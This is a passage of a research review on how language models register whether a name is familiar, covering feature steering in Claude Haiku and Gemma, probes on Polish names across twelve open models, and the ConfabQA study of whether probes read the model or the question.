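The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing each group of features in Haiku itself. The table gives the probabilities that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports for the first word of the answer. The strengths are multiples of a group's normal activity, and a negative multiple pushes that activity below zero.

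| Question about | Change | Most likely first words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batkin | none | start of a refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | "known answer" at +5× | chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, start of a refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "can't answer" at −10× | chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | "unknown name" at −20× | chess 88%, soccer 2%, hockey 2% |
| Jordan | none | basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "can't answer" at +20× | start of a refusal 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
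| Jordan | "known answer" at −20× | openings that lead to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91%, "No" 5% |
| Jordan | "unknown name" at +20× | basketball 99% |

Five of the six changes had the effect the graph predicts. All three changes to the Batkin question turned a near-certain refusal into an invented fact. In one, Haiku gave "Chess" a probability of 88 percent even though Batkin doesn't exist, so a high probability for an answer is not good evidence that the model has learned the fact.

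The last change, turning up the unknown-name features, should have made Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. But it still answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features barely changed. Turning the unknown-name features up further broke the model's output before it produced a refusal. The Jordan features may suppress the refusal so strongly that extra input from the unknown-name group can't overcome it. The line in the graph from "unknown name" to "can't answer" may also be partly wrong.

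The failure is still useful as a partial control because it shows that some features can receive a push of 20 times normal activity without making Haiku refuse. The entity-recognition experiments lack the comparison with random features that Ferrando and colleagues ran in Gemma, and this is the nearest substitute.

All the strengths are far outside the normal range. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the features they found are only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's objection to the Gemma steering therefore applies here too.

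### A wrong paper by a familiar researcher

The researchers then looked for a hallucination that occurs without intervention. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Haiku replied that he might be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper. The "can't answer" features were active, along with two features that appear to represent unknown names, while the "known answer" features were all inactive.

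Turning up the known-answer features changed Haiku's answer in stages. At +5×, Haiku described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers, but still didn't name one. At +15×, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a work about ethical decisions in business.

Batson is a published researcher, so his name very probably appeared in Haiku's training text, but the features for unknown names were still active. Their activity therefore doesn't show that a name was absent from the training text.

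Andrej Karpathy is much better known. When the researchers asked Haiku for one of his papers, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous 2012 paper which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote without Karpathy.

Several of the known-answer and known-entity features that let Haiku answer the Jordan question correctly were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They reduced activity in the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, both groups became more active and Haiku declined to name a paper instead of giving a wrong answer.

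To answer the question about Karpathy, Haiku had to link his name to the title of something he wrote. It linked his name to deep learning, and deep learning to a famous paper, which gave a plausible but wrong answer. The known-answer features seem to respond to the name, and nothing in the account suggests that they respond to whether a correct title is available. This made no difference in the Jordan question, because his sport is the fact most closely tied to his name. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess about what it is likely to know given the name.

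In one of the longer replies that the researchers print for this question, Haiku says Karpathy co-wrote the ImageNet paper, then takes this back and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", a 2015 paper he did write. Haiku had therefore learned at least one correct title but gave a wrong one first. The error may have been a failure to retrieve the fact rather than a lack of it. Either way, the familiarity features did not guarantee that the first title would be right.

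When the researchers inhibited the known-answer features, Haiku declined to pick a paper without more context, but its response still described Karpathy as the author of numerous influential papers. The inhibition therefore didn't remove everything the model had learned about him, and some of his familiarity must be available through other features.

These features are better evidence that a name is familiar to the model than that the model can answer a particular question about the person. Anyone who read them as a sign of knowledge would trust the wrong answer about Karpathy. They are also poor evidence that a particular article was in the training data, because a well-known author's name at the top could activate them even if it wasn't.

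### How far the evidence goes

The account is based on four names, two kinds of question and one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only the successful cases. On the other prompts, the method might have missed the same mechanism, or the model might have been doing something else. The estimate covers every behavior in the study, so it is weak evidence of how often this circuit explains a refusal.

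Anthropic says that analyzing each prompt this way takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt is only tens of words long. That rules out a test on thousands of names like the one in Gemma.

The transcoder also imitates Haiku imperfectly. The researchers fill the gaps with *error nodes*, uninterpretable terms that stand for whatever the features miss. They take the attention patterns directly from Haiku without explaining them, so the graph doesn't explain why the model copies information about Jordan from his name to the place where the answer begins.

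Changing the features in Haiku itself answers part of this objection, but the test is not fully independent. The researchers hold features in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the measured feature activity. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, and most of the table above reports such changes.

Haiku's mechanism broadly matches Gemma 2's, but the interventions that work are nearly opposite. In Gemma, the unknown-name latent strongly affected refusals, and the known-name latent affected them only slightly. In Haiku, turning up the unknown-name features did not change the answer about Jordan, while turning up the known-answer features cut the chance of a refusal about Batkin from 99.7 to 9 percent. The results may differ because Ferrando and colleagues also steered tokens after the name, where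 their unknown-name direction may have acted more like Haiku's "can't answer" features. The Gemma study has much stronger evidence that its latents separate known from unknown names in general, while the Haiku study gives a more complete account of how such features could lead to an answer or a refusal.

### Tests on other models

Researchers at several organizations have since rebuilt the method for open models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reviewed this work and reported that it reproduced many of the original findings, including that Gemma 2 2B uses "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". None of the reproductions they describe covers the refusal circuit, so the review supports the method more than it supports this result.

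The review also notes that an attribution graph explains why a model gave the output it did, but not why it didn't give another one, and lists finding the important suppressive links as an open problem. The main claim about Jordan concerns such a link, since it explains why Haiku did not refuse. The original researchers worked around this limitation by tracing what lowered the "can't answer" features in the Jordan question, but they had to know from the Batkin question which features to look at.

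*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, reused the Jordan and Batkin pair in the base version of Gemma. The base model had no default refusal. It continued the sentence about Jordan with "basketball" (72.8 percent probability) and the one about Batkin with "golf" (12.1 percent). The experimenter then turned up, in the Batkin sentence, the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. At twice their normal activity, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 percent, but at five times it fell to 1.6 percent.

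This supports the Haiku circuit less than it may appear to, because the transplanted features carry everything specific to Jordan, presumably including his sport. They could therefore produce "basketball" without any general signal of familiarity. In Haiku, the known-answer features made the model say "Chess", which is better evidence that these features allow an answer without supplying its content.

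The write-up's other tests were evidence against a small, identifiable circuit. Removing all 4,697 Jordan features lowered the prediction of "basketball" by about 30 points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by 29 on average. Removing the 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names lowered the prediction by 1.8 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for 535 random features. The shared features therefore had a slightly larger effect per feature. These tests used a base model, which has no trained refusal to suppress, so they could not confirm or refute the central claim about Haiku.

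Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, has the opposite default: it attempts an answer unless a special trigger makes it refuse. The trigger is apparently a sign that the question is about recent events. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about something after its training data ended. On 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, it never refused and got about two thirds wrong. Kazei also searched 32,768 features for one that marks a wrong answer and found none, although he found one for the opening words of a refusal.

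Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma and Claude because it refused 97.5 percent of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. This evidence is only behavioral, so it doesn't distinguish a model that refuses by default from one trained to refuse when a question contains a recent date. He suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after its initial training, which is plausible and fits the difference between Haiku's replies with and without the chat format. If he is right, an answer from Haiku is weak evidence that it recognizes the name, and an answer from Qwen3-1.7B is hardly any evidence.

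More recent models still mostly deny knowing invented people. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know 5.1 percent of invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9 percent. A default refusal like Haiku's could produce these rates, but so could other mechanisms, and the study recorded only the models' answers. The models did much worse with slightly altered names of real public figures. Sonnet matched 66.0 percent of these to the real person, Luna 79.2 percent and Flash 95.3 percent. The models may have been sensibly correcting a spelling mistake, but this means a model can claim to recognize a name that never appeared in its training data.

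## Twelve open models on Polish names: a signal that most never act on

A model that almost never refuses can still have a strong familiarity signal. Two preprints from July 2026, both by Grzegorz Brzezinka, examine this in open models with questions about Polish people and cities. The earlier one covers four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion (1.5B to 11B) parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The later one, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, covers twelve models from four families. Two of the families, Bielik and PLLuM, were trained heavily on Polish text. The other two, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, are multilingual.

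### Reading the model before it answers

The prompt for a person is "Kim jest Robert Lewandowski? Odpowiedz jednym zdaniem.", which means "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." For a city, "who" becomes "what". Brzezinka runs the model once on this prompt and reads its activations at the last token, before the model starts its answer.

Ferrando and colleagues read Gemma 2's activations at the last token of the name, several tokens before the end of the prompt. That position gave slightly better separation in Bielik too, but a rare string of letters can disturb the activations there whether or not the name was in the training data. The last token of the prompt is safer because it is the same for every name, though information about the spelling can still reach it from earlier tokens.

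The Bielik study used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four groups: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Besides a linear probe, Brzezinka tried two simple measures of how widely activity spreads over the neurons of a layer. If neuron i has activity aᵢ, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The *inverse participation ratio* is the sum of the squared shares, Σ pᵢ². In a layer of four neurons with activities 3, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.75, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083, so the ratio is 0.58. If all four neurons were equally active, it would be 0.25. The other measure is the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which rises as activity spreads out. The idea was that retrieving stored facts might concentrate activity in a few neurons, while inventing an answer might spread it.

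The better of these two measures separated famous from invented names with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and model. The probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Brzezinka chose the best layer after seeing the results, but when he chose it on half of the athletes and tested on the other half, the simple measures still averaged 0.93 to 0.97. Their scores also depend on his choice to cut off the highest 1 percent of activities. He tried three other settings in the smallest model, and all gave lower scores, though none below 0.83.

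Famous athletes also separated cleanly from obscure real ones, so the odd spelling of invented names can't be the main explanation. But the simple measures also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, and the probe reached 0.82 to 0.91. Brzezinka treats this separation as an upper limit on what spelling and plausibility contribute. It could also be a weak signal of exposure during training, since only the obscure athletes are real. The comparison between obscure and invented athletes matters most for a membership judgment, but the design can't distinguish between these two explanations.

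### Recognizing an athlete without getting the facts right

The signal was already near its maximum in the 1.5B model, while accuracy rose steeply with size. Under strict grading, the four models, from smallest to largest, answered correctly all five times for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Under lenient grading, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

Brzezinka then looked only at the famous athletes and tried to separate those the model described correctly from those it got wrong. The probe scored 0.93 in the 11B model, but the incorrect group had only nine athletes. In the 1.5B model, where the groups were nearly equal in size, it scored 0.58 on one version of the test. The results were too inconsistent to show that these activations predict whether an answer will be right.

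Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.78 to 0.87 at predicting wrong answers in the three larger models. Brzezinka concludes that it succeeds where the activation measures fail. But part of its advantage probably comes from an easier mix of athletes. Its scores cover all 126, including invented ones whom no model could describe correctly, while the activation scores cover only the 42 famous ones.

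An earlier probe had more success. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict what share of common questions about a subject a model would answer correctly. They gave the model "This document describes" followed by the name, and averaged the hidden states at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way up the model. A probe used this average to produce a score between 0 and 1. On held-out subjects, the score's correlation with accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68 in six models, while the correlation between Wikipedia page views and accuracy was at most 0.32.

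This doesn't contradict the Bielik result. Gottesman and Geva sampled 3,472 subjects that a model might know well or hardly at all, while Brzezinka looked for differences within a small group of famous people. Their probe also estimates how many questions a model will get right, not which ones.

Gottesman and Geva also changed exposure directly, which few of these studies do. They further trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but the probe's scores for them stayed roughly constant. For 85 of those other subjects, the researchers copied the hidden states past the later layers of the retrained model and recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. A familiarity signal can therefore persist after the model stops answering correctly.

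### Names in ten bands of popularity

A contrast between famous and invented names can't show whether the signal is graded. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka therefore sampled 300 real names for each of the same four groups, 1,200 in all. Each name had an article in the Polish Wikipedia, and he took 30 from each tenth of a ranking by a year of page views. He also included 60 invented names per group, 240 in all, chosen so that the number of tokens in a name was almost no help in telling whether it was real.

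For each model, he trained a probe to separate names in the top three bands from invented ones. He then computed the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views for the real names only. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the names in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The table gives the average over the four groups.

| Family | Correlation with page views, by model size |
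| --- | --- |
| Bielik | 1.5B: 0.35; 4.5B: 0.43; 7B: 0.44; 11B: 0.57 |
| PLLuM | 4B: 0.29; 8B: 0.36; 12B: 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 | E4B: 0.09; 12B: 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B: 0.08; 4B: −0.01; 14B: 0.11 |

Polish training is the more likely explanation for the pattern. Size can't explain it, because the smallest Bielik model has a much higher correlation than the 14B Qwen model. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new Polish corpus of 140 billion tokens and notes that Polish usually makes up a very small part of multilingual training data. Such a corpus probably contains many more texts about moderately known Polish writers and athletes than multilingual training data does.

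The best evidence comes from comparing two PLLuM models with the models they were built on. The correlation was 0.10 for Mistral NeMo 12B and 0.28 for its PLLuM version, and 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for its PLLuM version. The models in each pair share an architecture, size and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the further training must account for the rise. Brzezinka attributes the rise to Polish text alone, which is slightly too strong because Kocoń and colleagues also trained their chat models on Polish instructions and on examples of preferred answers.

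Brzezinka classifies Bielik as a model trained on Polish from the start, but Kocoń and colleagues describe Bielik v3 as an adaptation of Qwen. If they are right, the gap between Bielik and Qwen3 also suggests that later Polish training has an effect, though less clearly, because Bielik may have started from a different version of Qwen.

Brzezinka reports a very small p-value for the difference between the Polish-adapted models and the rest, but he warns that models in one family share data and methods, so the sample is closer to four families than to twelve independent models. His measure of spread also gives less clear results than the probe. Its correlation with page views was zero in PLLuM 4B and 0.19 in Gemma-4-12B.

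Gemma 4 and Qwen3 may still have a graded signal despite their low correlations. In a control for the Bielik study, Brzezinka trained probes on famous and obscure real names, and in Gemma-4-12B the probes separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.94. The later probes learned to separate popular names from invented ones instead, and may have relied on a difference that has little to do with popularity. The famous names in the Bielik study were also much more famous than most of the names in the top band.

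Accuracy also rose with popularity. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6 percent of the time in the least popular band and 68 percent in the most popular. In the most popular band, PLLuM-12B was correct 43 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B only 16 percent. Popularity could drive both accuracy and the probe's score, but in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B the score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and the type of name.

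He also claims that the probe is better than page views for deciding which of Bielik's answers to trust. But he reports 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, on a measure he defines elsewhere as better when lower, so either the claim or the numbers must be wrong. Page views are also a rough stand-in for exposure, because they come from a recent year and not from the time of training. Counts from the training text, which exist for a few open models, are a better measure.

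### How much spelling alone gives away

For the largest model in each family, Brzezinka tested a probe on 240 real and 80 invented names left out of the probe's training data. The AUROCs were 0.934 for Bielik-11B, 0.903 for PLLuM-12B, 0.871 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.859 for Qwen3-14B.

He then tried to separate the same kinds of name without a language model. A simple classifier using only short runs of letters reached 0.786. It had no information about who these people were, so the invented names must differ systematically in spelling from the real ones, even though Brzezinka built them to look like normal Polish names. Length and token count alone gave at most 0.61.

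An AUROC of 0.786 means that, given one real and one invented name, the spelling classifier rates the invented one as more likely to be real 21 percent of the time. The probes make this error 7 to 14 percent of the time, which is between a third and two thirds less often. The hidden states therefore contain information that this classifier could not extract from the letters.

The extra information may not be familiarity with the names. The 0.786 that Brzezinka calls a ceiling for spelling is only the best score among the classifiers he tried. A language model is trained on far more Polish than a classifier that gets a few hundred names. It could have learned which surnames are common, which first names go with which generation, or which endings suit a village, and all of this would help it spot an invented name. Brzezinka didn't match the names for how common their parts were.

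The size of the gap also doesn't measure how much of the signal comes from familiarity. A probe may rely on spelling for most names and on something else for a few, or the two kinds of evidence may overlap. A better test, which Brzezinka suggests as a next step, would use real names that first appeared after the model's training ended. These names would have natural spelling, but the model would not have seen them.

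The popularity results help decide between the two explanations, at least for some models. In Bielik and PLLuM, the probe's score rises with page views among real names, which the spelling of invented names can't explain. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the score is nearly the same for famous writers and writers whose articles few people read, but lower for invented writers. This is what we would expect if the probe were mostly detecting how the invented names were built. The evidence that these probes detect exposure is therefore much weaker for Gemma and Qwen, even though their AUROCs are not far below PLLuM's.

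Brzezinka also tested whether the probes depend on the wording of the question. He applied probes trained on Polish questions to English questions about the same names, and vice versa. They kept 96 to 101 percent of their original AUROC. When he tested them on new names as well, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100 percent and the Gemma probes 74 to 93 percent. The names stayed in Polish throughout, so this rules out a dependence on the question but not on the spelling of the name.

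### Three models that never refuse and one that mostly refuses people

Brzezinka also sampled five answers for each of the 320 test names, or 1,600 per model. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never refused, even though 400 of each model's answers were about names he had invented. Their hidden states separated real from invented names with AUROCs of at least 0.859, but their answers didn't reflect this distinction.

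Gemma-4-12B often refused, but how often depended heavily on the type of name. It refused 64 percent of the time for real writers, 58 percent for athletes and 52 percent for musicians, but only 3 percent for cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies rather than a test of what the model knows. Calling an unfamiliar name a town in Poland is also a much safer guess than inventing a career for someone.

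These refusals are a poor guide to whether a name is real. Gemma refused in 62 percent of answers about invented names (246 of 400) and 44 percent of answers about real ones (533 of 1,200). As a yes-or-no test for invented names, refusal would have an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.87 for the probe on the same model. This is partly because Gemma almost never refused when asked about city names.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may discourage refusals, and Brzezinka didn't test Bielik without it. But it can't fully explain why the models differ. In the Bielik study's control experiment, which used the same instruction, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 7 of 42 famous athletes, 28 of 42 obscure ones and 24 of 42 invented ones. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B didn't refuse all five times for any name. So whether a model refuses seems to depend on its training and perhaps its size, not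 only on whether it has a familiarity signal.

A developer could attach a probe to a model that never refuses and use it to send unfamiliar names to a search engine before the model answers. The probe is less suited to catching wrong answers in general. Averaged over the four models, every method that checked the model's completed answer did better than the probe, although this advantage came mainly from Gemma, where the grader usually marked refusals as correct.

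### Steering refusals in Gemma-4-12B

To test whether the signal can affect refusals, Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B, the only large model that refused at all. He used the 126 athletes from the Bielik study. At layer 30 of 48, he subtracted the average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones. He then added the resulting direction to every token at that layer, with a positive strength to make a name seem more familiar and a negative strength to make it seem less familiar.

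| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Pushed toward "familiar" | Pushed toward "unfamiliar" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

For the obscure and invented athletes together, the refusal rate fell from 0.73 to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Pushing the model toward "familiar" had a much larger effect than in the earlier Gemma 2 experiments, where the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly.

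The pushes were also smaller than those in Gemma 2, which were about twice the length of the hidden state. Brzezinka scaled them to the average size of the hidden state's 3,840 entries. The push that made Gemma refuse every famous name works out to about 39 percent of the hidden state's length, and the push that removed all refusals to about 13 percent. However, Brzezinka steered every token, including those of the answer as the model wrote it, so the total disturbance may still have been large.

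He compared the familiarity direction with random directions of the same length. The random directions never produced a refusal, but at the strengths that mattered they turned all the output into gibberish. This shows that a large push alone doesn't cause the effect. It doesn't show that only familiarity would, because the random pushes never left the model able to answer or refuse normally.

#### A separate direction late in the model

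Brzezinka had first checked whether the signal predicts which names Gemma refuses. Among famous athletes it did, with an AUROC of 0.955, and Gemma mostly refused the ones whose activations looked less familiar. Among obscure and invented athletes, the signal in the middle layers barely predicted refusals, with an AUROC of about 0.6, but a probe on the late layers could still pick out the refused names, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98.

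He therefore built a refusal direction at layer 44 from the difference between unfamiliar names that Gemma refused and those it didn't. This direction is almost at right angles to the familiarity direction. Pushing against it cut refusals for unfamiliar names from 0.73 to 0.36, while pushing along it raised them by only 5 to 7 points and had no effect on refusals for famous names. This fits a model in which familiarity is registered in the middle layers and the refusal is determined later, with other factors also affecting the result.

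Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They built a direction in nearly the same way, from the difference between average hidden states for real and invented things. A probe on those hidden states separated the two perfectly, but steering with the direction made the model refuse less instead of more. A direction based on words that typically open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", had more effect and was almost at right angles to the directions that detect invented things.

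Both studies can be right. Galeone and colleagues also found two directions that each separated real from invented things almost perfectly, though the directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Many directions can therefore separate real from invented names, and there is no reason to expect all of them to affect refusals. Many of the invented names in the Gemma 2 study, such as "Norlandia", are obviously made up. Brzezinka's direction depends less on how invented names look, because it also contrasts famous names with obscure real ones.

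Galeone and colleagues found a similar angle in four models and interpreted it as a general gap between detecting and acting. Part of that consistency probably comes from their method, because they chose the words used to define their directions by hand and the lists overlap. More usefully, they found that the models behaved differently despite the similar angle. Llama 3.2 1B refused to answer questions about any of the invented names, while Gemma made up answers to most of the questions it was asked.

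#### What the steering result leaves open

The steering shows that a familiarity direction can control Gemma-4-12B's refusals, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse. Che and Li test for such use by disturbing the familiarity signal at an early layer, restoring it at a later one, and measuring how much of the original behavior returns. Restoring it reversed 9 percent of the change in refusals in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. On a grammatical task where the model clearly did use the features being tested, the figure was 88 percent. Brzezinka didn't run this kind of test but says one would be necessary.

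The sample was also small, with 42 athletes in each group, so the refusal rate of 0.24 for famous ones could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.39. Brzezinka also estimated the directions from the same athletes he tested them on, which can exaggerate an effect. When he rebuilt the familiarity direction from some of the athletes, it separated the others about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.80. But he didn't repeat the steering on new names, other types of name or another model.

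A single author wrote both preprints and graded the answers mainly with Anthropic's Claude models. In the twelve-model study, a grader from OpenAI agreed with Claude on 90 percent of a sample, and most of the disagreements were over whether to count Gemma's refusals as correct. The AUROCs for real and invented names don't depend on a grader, so they are more reliable than the accuracy results.

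## Three small models: whether a probe reads the model or the question

Brzezinka's spelling classifier picked out many invented names without using a language model. A question's wording can likewise reveal whether a model is likely to fail. If a model does badly on cinema, a classifier that uses the word "film" will predict many of its errors. A probe could score well in the same way, since hidden states also carry information about the question's wording.

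Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions, to find out how much a probe learns from the model and how much from the question. He put the questions to three small chat models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

### When "unknown" means "recent"

Researchers can easily find questions a model can't answer by asking about events after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. They often compare these with easy questions about earlier facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly and 5 of 100 recent ones. A classifier that predicts an error whenever a question mentions a recent year would be right for 185 of the 200 questions, even though it has no information about the model's knowledge.

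ConfabQA therefore adds questions that are obscure but probably had their answers in the training data. They cover science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B answered them as follows.

| Group | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 246 | 147 |

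The first two groups contain 296 questions, and Qwen got 156 of them wrong. Within these groups, a probe can't predict errors by detecting recent dates.

Qwen didn't decline any of the 156 questions it got wrong. Asked who was US president from 1909 to 1913, it named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft, with an average probability of about 95 percent per token. Its refusals typically begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", which fits the trigger described earlier, a sign that the question is about recent events. Missing knowledge alone doesn't trigger a refusal, and such a sign doesn't always trigger one either, since Qwen gave wrong answers to 246 of the later questions. The exact refusal rate means little because 330 of the later questions come from files that Kazei designed to elicit refusals.

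The cutoff is not exact. According to the dates in the data set, the answers to 107 of the "after" questions were already true before the stated cutoff. Qwen also appears to have learned some later facts about technology companies during its chat training.

### How much the wording predicts

Kazei trained four classifiers that didn't use the hidden states. One used the words and word pairs in the question, and another used features such as its length and any year it mentioned. A third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a label for the question's expected difficulty. He then calculated the probe's margin, which is its accuracy at its best layer minus the accuracy of the best of the four classifiers. If the probe only picks up information about the question, the margin should be close to zero.

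| Model and prediction | Best classifier without hidden states | Probe | Margin in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, refusal or wrong answer | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Gemma, refusal or wrong answer | 67.6% | 83.9% | +16.3 |
| Llama, refusal or wrong answer | 93.6% | 95.8% | +2.2 |
| Qwen, correct or not, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Qwen, correct or not, both groups before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
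| Qwen, correct or not, obscure questions only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

In Qwen and Gemma, the hidden states contain information about an upcoming refusal that these classifiers couldn't get from the question. Llama's small margin is less informative because the probe had little room to improve. Llama declined so many questions that always predicting a refusal would be right 91.9 percent of the time.

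The margins for predicting whether Qwen's answer will be correct are within the variation between different splits of the data. Without the difficulty label, which a text classifier wouldn't normally have, the margin on all questions would be 4.5 points. Even then, a text classifier could match most of the probe's apparent success at predicting errors by using the question's wording.

The contrast between refusal and correctness in Qwen depends partly on who grades the answers. Qwen graded its own answers in the main analysis, but Kazei also had a Gemini model with web search grade them. Gemini marked 38 of the 147 replies that Qwen had counted as refusals as wrong answers. One reply claimed that the United States had no Treasury secretary in January 2025. With Gemini's grades, the refusal probe's margin over the word-based classifier fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's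 margin rose from 6.0 to 9.8. This weakens the table's evidence that Qwen's hidden states reveal refusals much better than errors.

A refusal signal could also appear in a model that has no sense of what it knows. Qwen's refusal probe works best at the last layer, where the hidden state determines the first word of the answer. Kazei converted the probe's weights into scores for possible next words, and the ten highest were all versions of "as". The probe may only be detecting that Qwen is about to write "As of my knowledge cutoff".

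Whether a larger model answers correctly can also be partly predicted from the question alone. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) used a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a vector. A classifier on these vectors predicted, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 across six data sets, whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no information about Llama's hidden states, and the encoder is too small to have stored many facts.

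On ParaRel, a set of questions about single facts, the encoder reached 0.83 and a probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89. Seo and colleagues then trained and tested on different subject areas, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by learning which areas Llama was weak in. The encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, so the probe's lead doubled. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the model. Easy cues in the test questions can inflate a probe's score and also hide how much it adds over the encoder.

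### Why forcing the first word worked as well as steering

To find out what controls Qwen's refusals, Kazei derived the three directions mentioned earlier, which are 50 to 81 degrees apart. One comes from the probe that separates refusals from wrong answers. The second belongs to a sparse autoencoder latent that was active on every refusal and on about half of the wrong answers. He found the third by searching for the direction that most increases the probability of words that open a refusal.

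He added each direction once, at the last token of the question, for 30 questions Qwen had answered incorrectly. Scaled to about 0.9 times the length of the hidden state, the probe direction made 97 percent of the answers open like a refusal, but only 30 percent were refusals. In the rest, Qwen went on to answer the question. For example, it had originally said that Luis Llosa directed the film *Emilia Pérez*. With the probe direction added, it began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez. The director was Jacques Audiard.

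The other two directions produced refusals in 27 and 30 percent of cases at this strength. Kazei then left the hidden states unchanged and forced the answer to begin with "As", which produced refusals in 37 percent of cases. Forcing "No" produced them in 27 percent. With 30 questions, the difference between 27 and 37 percent is only three answers.

This agreement follows from where he applied the push. He changed the output of Qwen's last layer, after which Qwen only has to score the possible first words. The push can affect the rest of the answer only through the word Qwen writes and reads back. If the push selects "As", the continuation has to be the same as when the experimenter types "As". The experiment therefore couldn't have found a push that changes the rest of the answer in any other way.

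It also explains how directions so far apart can have the same effect. A direction only has to raise the score of a word like "As" above the alternatives, and its other components can be almost anything. The probe direction needed about twice as strong a push as the latent, presumably because less of it contributes to that score.

The results of pushing Qwen's hidden state away from refusal also fit this account. A push about 0.3 times as long as the hidden state turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while random pushes of the same length changed at most one. Qwen had no correct answer to give when it refused, except perhaps in a few cases. In the opposite experiment, the strongest push toward refusal made every previously correct answer open like a refusal, but 53 percent still gave the right fact.

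The steering thus controls how an answer begins, but it can't show whether unfamiliarity caused the original refusals, because by the last layer Qwen has already done nearly all the computation that leads to a refusal. The test in Gemma 2 2B is more informative because Kazei applied the push at layer 19 of 26, so later layers could respond to it. A push about 0.3 times as long as the hidden state turned 30 percent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 7 percent for two random directions.

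### Recalling a subject and getting the answer right

Even if hidden states contain information about the model, they predict its errors poorly in some tests. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that this is because hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Barack Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, so a model might use that association both when it correctly names Chicago as the city where he taught law and when it wrongly names it as his birthplace. If the model says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has no such association to draw on.

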